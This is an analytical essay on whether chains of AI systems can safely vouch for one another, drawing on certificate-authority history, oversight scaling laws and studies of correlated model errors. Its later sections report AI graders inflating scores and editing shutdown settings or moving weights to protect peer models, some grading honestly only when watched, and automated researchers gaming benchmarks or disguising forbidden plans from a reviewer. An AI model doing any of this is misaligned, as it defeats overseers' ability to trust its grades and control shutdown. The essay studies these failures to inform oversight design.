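The percentages in the next few paragraphs are invented. Here, a voucher is "sound" if people can rely on its approvals. If each approval in a chain has a 99% chance of producing another sound voucher, a chain of ten approvals is sound throughout with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

Suppose each approved system approves three more. After four rounds there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 vouchers. If each has an independent 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that at least one is unsound is 1 − 0.99¹²¹, or about 70%. The chain from the first voucher to any one in the last round contains only five systems, so the chance that it includes an unsound one is about 5%. Someone who examined only one chain could therefore greatly underestimate the risk across the whole system.

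If any single voucher's approval is enough for any claim, an adversary needs only one unsound voucher, as with certificate authorities on the web. Limiting what each voucher may vouch for would greatly reduce this risk. If the 121 vouchers were split into 11 fields of 11 each, the chance that a given field has at least one unsound voucher would be about 10%.

An unsound voucher also casts doubt on everything below it. If people stop trusting one of the three systems approved in the first round, they must also re-examine the 39 systems that descend from it. Together, these 40 systems make up about a third of the total. On average, only 1.2 of the 121 vouchers would be unsound, but 5.4 would be unsound or have an unsound voucher above them.

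#### When vouchers share their flaws

AI vouchers are unlikely to fail independently, because developers often train them on similar data or derive one from another. In the next table, each voucher's chance of being unsound stays at about 1%, and only the share of that chance that comes from a common cause changes.

| Source of the flaws | At least one of 121 is unsound | All 121 are unsound |
|---|---|---|
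| Each voucher separately | 70% | practically never |
| Half separate, half shared | 46% | 0.5% |
| Entirely shared | 1% | 1% |

When AI vouchers share all their flaws, failures happen on fewer occasions, but every voucher fails at once, so a second opinion adds no protection. Suppose a claim needs two vouchers, each with a 1% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01%, but if they share all their flaws, it is still 1%. A developer that tests many near-copies of one system and finds no disagreement has therefore learned very little about whether they are sound.

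#### Whether later links can repair earlier ones

Multiplying 99% by itself for each handover is correct only if faults are never corrected. Clymer and Redwood Research hope that later systems will correct them. Suppose that a sound system still has a 1% chance of being followed by an unsound one, but an unsound system has a 50% chance of being followed by a sound one. The chance that the latest system is unsound then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, however long the chain becomes. After ten handovers, the latest system would be sound about 98% of the time instead of 90%.

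So the dispute is mainly about the 50% figure. An honest system with a fault might well help its developers find the fault, but a system that is deliberately deceiving them would try to pass its aims on to its successor, and the chance of repair could fall to almost nothing. Redwood Research's estimate therefore depends heavily on its decision to set scheming aside.

#### How long the steps should be

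Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to replace invented probabilities with measured ones. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat a system that wants to escape oversight, and gave each model a rating for each role, as in chess. An overseer rated *G* defeats a system rated *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

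In a chain, each defeated system becomes the overseer of a stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. The table below applies their formula to a final system that is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The second column assumes that overseer and overseen would be evenly matched at equal ability. The third column gives the overseer a built-in advantage of 400 points.

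| Steps in the chain | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |

Smaller steps are central to Clymer's case, but in this model they help only if overseeing is easier than escaping. Even then, too many steps lower the chance of success.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues calculated success rates of 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which players look for a hidden killer), 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. The rates fell further for larger gaps. These are poor odds for anything important, but the games only roughly resemble real oversight. In the escape game, for instance, one language model only described what it would do, and another decided whether it had escaped. The mathematical model also doesn't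 allow for the repair that Clymer hopes for, because one lost game ends the chain.

### Certificates for AI agents

Companies and researchers are also giving AI agents actual certificates and other signed credentials. The agents in question are programs that use AI to act for somebody, for instance by making a purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things that a website or another agent should be able to verify:

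- it is dealing with an AI agent
- the agent acts for a particular human user
- the agent has permission for what it is trying to do

An agent can meet all three conditions and still make a terrible purchase. The credential shows whose agent it is and what it may do, but not whether it has good judgement.

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) is the closest to the web's system. It gives agents certificates that chain up to a trusted root and uses the same kind of revocation list. Without a rule limiting which names each authority may certify, it would also repeat the weakness that exposed Google's users when DigiNotar was compromised.

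*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) adds that in ANS a registration authority validates an agent's identity and capabilities before the certificate authority signs. Comodo's Italian partner had the same role. The registration authority's job may be harder than the partner's, because an agent's name can include what it does and which rules it meets. One example name describes a document translator from AcmeCorp and ends in "hipaa", after the American health privacy law. Testing control of a domain takes seconds, while checking whether software complies with a privacy law takes expert judgement. A certificate that includes such a claim looks as reliable as one that states only a name.

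Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely supported protocol for communication between agents, takes a looser approach. According to Tyk's *A2A protocol*, it has been under the Linux Foundation since June 2025 and reached version 1.0 in 2026. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, skills and addresses. The agent's operator writes the card, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists signatures as optional.

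*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that even when a card has a valid signature, the recipient still needs a policy on which issuers to accept, where to get their keys, and what to do when a key is revoked. A2A leaves each recipient to decide who may vouch for whom, which was the hardest question of 2011. A company could accept only one issuer for each supplier, which would be stricter than the web. But if most companies adopt the same long default list, that list will be equivalent to a browser's root store.

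The source of the key matters too. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a verifier that fetches the key from an address given with the signature. If the verifier accepts any address, an impostor can sign a false card and supply the address of their own key. Bernstein's *A2A v1.0*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, describes a server that publishes both its card and its keys. The signature confirms that the card came from the operator's own key store, so the operator is vouching for itself.

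Other designs limit what an agent may do. DigiCert's "Agent Passport" lists the operations, systems and environments open to an agent. The company's *AI Agent Trust Overview* also describes short-lived certificates, and DNS records in which a domain's owner can publish information about issuing authorities and permitted uses. These records could restrict a compromised authority as well as a careless one if the recipient of a credential checks them. The web's CAA records do not restrict a compromised authority, because only the authority checks them.

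*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes particularly narrow permissions. Before each transaction, its protocol looks up the agent's authority in the organisation's own records, checks that the evidence is up to date, and sets aside part of the agent's spending limit. It then issues a single-use credential. DigiNotar's forged Google certificate, by contrast, passed hundreds of thousands of checks in August 2011. A single-use credential would limit the damage from a theft, although an intruder who controlled the organisation's records could keep requesting new ones.

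Agents may also pass their authority on to other agents. An unfinished Internet-Draft from February 2026, submitted to the IETF, which publishes Internet standards, covers delegation to sub-agents. Delegation will need care because it is how the number of accepted authorities on the web grew unseen.

Each of these credentials describes an agent as it was when somebody signed the credential. DigiCert (2026) itself warns that agents' behaviour changes as their work changes, and that they collect permissions that no single person has reviewed. An agent may also read something after the signing that changes what it does next, whereas a website's key still belongs to the same site however many visitors it serves. Shorter certificate lifetimes help with stolen keys and outdated permissions, but renewing a certificate does not test the agent's judgement.

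### Advice can be partly right and partly checked

The comparison with certificates is weakest on checking. A browser can check a signature exactly but cannot test whether the authority was right to sign. No exact test shows that an AI voucher's judgement is sound, but people can often test part of what it says. For example, a programmer can run the code it recommends, ask it to explain a step, or consult a different system.

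*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If, for example, each check missed a false claim 20% of the time, five independent checks would all miss it about 0.03% of the time. Repeating a signature check would not have protected Google's users in Iran, because it gives the same result every time. A chain of AI vouchers could be safer than the web's certificates in this respect.

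A voucher may be right about everything people can check and wrong about the rest. It could approve nineteen good systems and one bad one, and the nineteen would look like an excellent record. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also cites experiments in which an adviser misled human judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. Checks work best on small, definite claims. Redwood Research expects that people will be unable to effectively check AI systems' work on making further deference go well, which is the work a chain of vouchers most needs checked.

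Partial reliability also makes the 1% in the earlier calculations too simple. An AI voucher may be excellent on code and poor on strategy, or reliable except in unusual cases. Before relying on one, people would need to know how often it is wrong about the kind of system it is judging, and whether other vouchers are wrong about the same systems.

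## Evidence on whether one AI's word about another can be relied on

Language models share mistakes much more often than they would by chance. A second AI voucher therefore adds some protection, but less than calculated earlier for independent vouchers.

### How far their errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It compared each pair among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and each pair among 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

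When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face data, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed on the wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if their companies and designs differed. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, yet consulting both would not have provided an independent second opinion. The names on web certificates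 were similarly misleading about how many independent companies held signing keys.

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score, κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

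If two models are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means the models always agree. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

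Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. On both tests, similarity rose with accuracy. The reason is unclear. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and a different type of architecture did not seem enough to make models err differently.

The two studies support each other less than they appear to, because both drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Kim and colleagues' HELM data are a better check. Some of the overlap may also come from faulty answer keys. If a key marks the right answer as wrong, accurate models will tend to give that same answer, which would make them look more alike. Both studies used models that are now at least a year and a half old. If the trend has continued, today's models overlap more, but neither study can show that it has.

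### What a second voucher adds

The similarity score gives a rough way to work out the value of a second opinion. Suppose two vouchers examine the same set of unsound systems, and each wrongly approves a share *e* of them. If their similarity on that set is κ, the share that both wrongly approve is

*e*² + κ*e*(1 − *e*)

The values of κ below are invented, since nobody has measured it for vouchers of this kind.

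| Similarity (κ) | Both approve, if each approves 10% | Both approve, if each approves 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A little similarity between vouchers increases their joint failure rate by the largest factor when they are most accurate. If each is wrong only 1% of the time, a κ of 0.1 makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Requiring two approvals is still worthwhile, because one voucher alone would let through nine times as many unsound systems. At a κ of 0.5, the second approval only halves the risk.

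Adding many more vouchers runs into the same problem, because 20 vouchers evidently do not provide 20 independent opinions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random from a set of 20 to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and some firms would have picked the same model, so shared error does not account for the whole gap.

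Anyone who wants to choose dissimilar vouchers needs to know which systems each one misjudges, because two vouchers with the same overall accuracy may fail on the same systems or on completely different ones. Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish their models' answers to each question alongside the total score. A public record of AI approvals would need the same level of detail, including the vouchers' verdicts on test systems with known faults.

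### A judge that marks from its own knowledge

Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers. Earlier researchers had found that these judges favour their own output, and the usual remedy was to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether that remedy is enough.

Researchers gave 39 models 8,707 multiple-choice questions and used the answer key to measure how accurate each model was and how closely its errors matched those of each of nine judge models. The 39 models then answered the same questions in their own words, and the nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the key.

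All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between mark and similarity was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Better models deserve better marks and may also resemble the judge more closely, so the researchers repeated the analysis with accuracy held constant. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice form and the Llama model 51%.

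An AI judge can favor models similar to itself without anything like loyalty. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. If the judge is right on 80% of the questions, an exact copy of it scores 100%, because the copy's mistakes match the key. A perfect model scores only 80%, because it is marked down on the questions the judge got wrong. Their data showed this pattern, with judges overstating the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understating the accuracy of stronger ones.

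This result is a problem for a chain of AI vouchers, since each system is supposed to approve one more capable than itself. The voucher would mark its successor down on the questions where the successor had improved on it, and pass the errors they shared. If developers trained several candidates and kept the one the voucher rated highest, they would tend to select for candidates that shared the voucher's errors. A second voucher from another company would correct part of this, but only where its errors differed from the first's.

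The marking experiments used questions with definite answers, but a voucher would often have to judge plans, explanations and behaviour. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows a good way to do that. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's marks with known correct answers, separately for each model it marks, which is sensible for systems whose work people can still check.

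### Graders that protect the system they grade

An AI judge may give the wrong mark even when it has the right answer. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all sometimes acted to save another AI system from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the six scenarios. In each of them the model under test, called the critic, had a routine office job that affected a second AI system, the peer:

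- In two scenarios the critic graded the peer's work, and a low grade meant that the company would shut the peer down. The designers made the work bad enough to fail. One version had the critic score 20 of the peer's answers, and the other had it grade a year of financial results that showed steady losses.
- In a third, the critic could also edit a settings file that switched the shutdown mechanism on or off.
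- A fourth compared the critic's grading when it had been told that people were monitoring it with its grading when it had not.
- In the last two, the critic moved or deleted files on a server that was about to close, where the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model) were among the files.

The critic also received a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, showing how well it had worked with the peer in the past. The score appeared in a company file, a stored memory or the instructions. Critics protected peers with high scores more often, but they also protected some uncooperative ones.

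Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that "peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all". This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the models were following orders, but not to the objection that the scenarios were leading. Each scenario gave the model a colleague, a history with that colleague and a threat to the colleague's existence, and a model might recognise this as a test or treat it as fiction.

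The replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. It found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, but their sizes varied. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also could not reproduce their published results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because its maker had changed the model. The 99% is so best read as the worst result from one set of conditions, not as a property of today's models.

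Another weakness is that some of the evidence that AI graders are unreliable depends on an AI grader. Both teams used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to extract the critics' grades and to decide whether a critic had refused the task. The replicators checked 50 of its decisions by hand. The researchers could count directly how often a critic moved the weights or changed the settings file.

#### Leniency or loyalty

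The replicators also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models they tried, critics protected the human about as much as the AI system. With 50 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI systems favor their own kind. The critics seem reluctant to give a grade that would harm somebody they have worked with.

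Other research does find that some models favour their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how far five models in seven settings acted as if another model's welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more towards copies of their own model family than towards other families. Opus 4.8 also did more for recipients that expressed more distress. The researchers call this "apparent" welfare regard because they can't tell from the outside what caused it. They did not study approvals, but a voucher that responds to distress might be easier on a candidate that says it is afraid of failing.

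A third experiment involved no grading. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) attributes it to Thilo Hagendorff of Stuttgart and his team. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another agent in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% in control runs. The researchers had only told the agents to explore their surroundings, so the agents had no assigned goal that a shutdown would have interrupted.

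Agents interfered less when the system facing shutdown was unfamiliar to them, and much less when the setting made shutdown look routine. Explicitly banning interference reduced it only partly. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated it, unless finishing that task would itself trigger the shutdown. This exception matters for vouching because a voucher's task can lead to another system's shutdown.

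These results suggest some easy precautions. A voucher could mark a system's work without being told whose work it is or what a low mark would lead to, and ordinary software could then apply the pass mark. People could also choose a voucher that has no history with the system. A second voucher would be a poor substitute for these precautions, since every model Potter and colleagues tested showed the behaviour.

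A public record would help if it included the graded work as well as the grade. The 20 answers in the grading scenario included mathematics and factual questions, which anyone with the answer key could grade again. But someone has to check the record, and Cloudflare's experience with the 1.1.1.1 certificates is a warning against assuming that somebody else will. Announced inspections would also be a poor way to judge a voucher. Fortune reports that some critics graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was.

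### Whether a flaw passes to the successor

An AI that vouches for its successor may also write the material that developers train the successor on. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that such material can carry a trait that nobody can see in it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentioned cats. They then trained a second model, the student, a little further on these numbers, a process called fine-tuning. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically named the cat.

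Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers have since found it in a small Gemma model. The trait could pass through the numbers when teacher and student shared a base model, the common starting point from which developers make several versions, but it generally did not when their base models differed. Cloud and colleagues argue that two copies of one base have nearly the same weights, so training the student to reproduce any of the teacher's output pulls its weights towards the teacher's, including the ones behind the trait. On their account, the same numbers don't have this effect on a model with different weights.

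*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers could avoid the problem by training successors another way. The effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, but the claim is hard to test on them because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the paper concentrates on models whose weights are public.

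A fondness for cats is also very different from a disposition to deceive. The experiments show that a trait can be passed on this way, but not how often a dangerous one would survive the rest of a successor's training.

Still, they show a limit of public records. If every line of the training data were published, an inspector would see only numbers and could read all of them without finding anything wrong. A useful record would state which model produced the data and whether that model shares a base with the one being trained. Using a teacher with a different base should prevent this kind of transmission, although, given Kim and colleagues' results, the two models may still make many of the same mistakes.

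Models pass on ordinary mistakes less reliably. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the large models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, while their small teachers averaged 79.2%. On questions that the teachers got wrong but the large models could have learned to answer from correct data, the trained models were right 71.9% of the time. They also gained more on tasks where their errors had differed from their teachers' before training.

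This gives some support to the hope that later systems will repair the faults of earlier ones, but the faults here were unintentional errors in answers that the researchers could check. The experiment did not test a small teacher that was trying to mislead its student.

### Testing the result instead of taking the voucher's word

The best evidence for letting AI systems improve other AI systems comes from an experiment in which nobody had to take the improving system's word. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work as an automated researcher on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), making claims that a source does not support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme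 in August 2026.

For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model and posted the result where all five could see it.

#### How the study measured success

The automated researchers tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for the fault in question. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

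share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of its gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an automated researcher could not win by doing well on the easy tests alone.

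Several further checks guarded against hollow victories:

- A method failed if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
- One more benchmark for each fault stayed hidden. The automated researchers did not know that it existed, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach.
- An automated auditing tool called Petri put the models through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.
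- Chen and colleagues repeated the best methods on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

The top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvement also carried over to the larger models and to almost all of the Petri tests. The gains did not generalise when the automated researchers had only one benchmark to work on.

The methods also scored higher than proposals from 28 human researchers with AI safety experience on all seven faults for which the humans submitted ideas. The comparison favors the automated methods, because the humans had up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct.

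#### Why this differs from an approval

In this study, an automated researcher handed over a trained model, and the evaluator measured how that model behaved. Exaggerated claims in the accompanying paper would not have changed the score. Other people can repeat the test using the code and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues have published. But when a voucher approves a system on its own judgement, the relying party gets only the conclusion, much as a browser receives a certificate without seeing the check behind it.

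The difference is one of degree, because the study still relied on AI judgement in several places. Language models graded some of the benchmarks. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 inspected each method's code before training, and Opus 4.8 also confirmed suspected cases of cheating afterwards. The researcher being inspected was also Opus 4.8, and the work on correlated errors gives more reason to avoid this arrangement than any other.

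Opus 4.8's inspections found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), though the true share may be higher. In 26 cases, the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the fault it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

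The repeated submissions illustrate a risk for any system of approvals. Suppose a voucher wrongly approves an unsound system 5% of the time, and its verdict varies at random from one attempt to the next. A developer who can submit that system 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one approval. A public record that lists only approvals would hide the repeated attempts, so it should list refusals too. The study's own records were good in this respect because each paper received a permanent identifier before anyone saw the result, so an automated researcher could not change its account of a method after learning the score.

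#### A model that trained a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a chain. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

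This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Petri was an independent test for the small models, whereas here it was the target Sonnet 5 was working towards. The early version had also already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding applies to the ten faults they measured, not to alignment as a whole.

Chen and colleagues' method needs a benchmark, and some faults have none because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to write one. Other faults may show up only over days of independent work, which would make each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive lengthy further training on other tasks. They also note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one with a stronger drive for high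 scores might tamper with the scoring itself.
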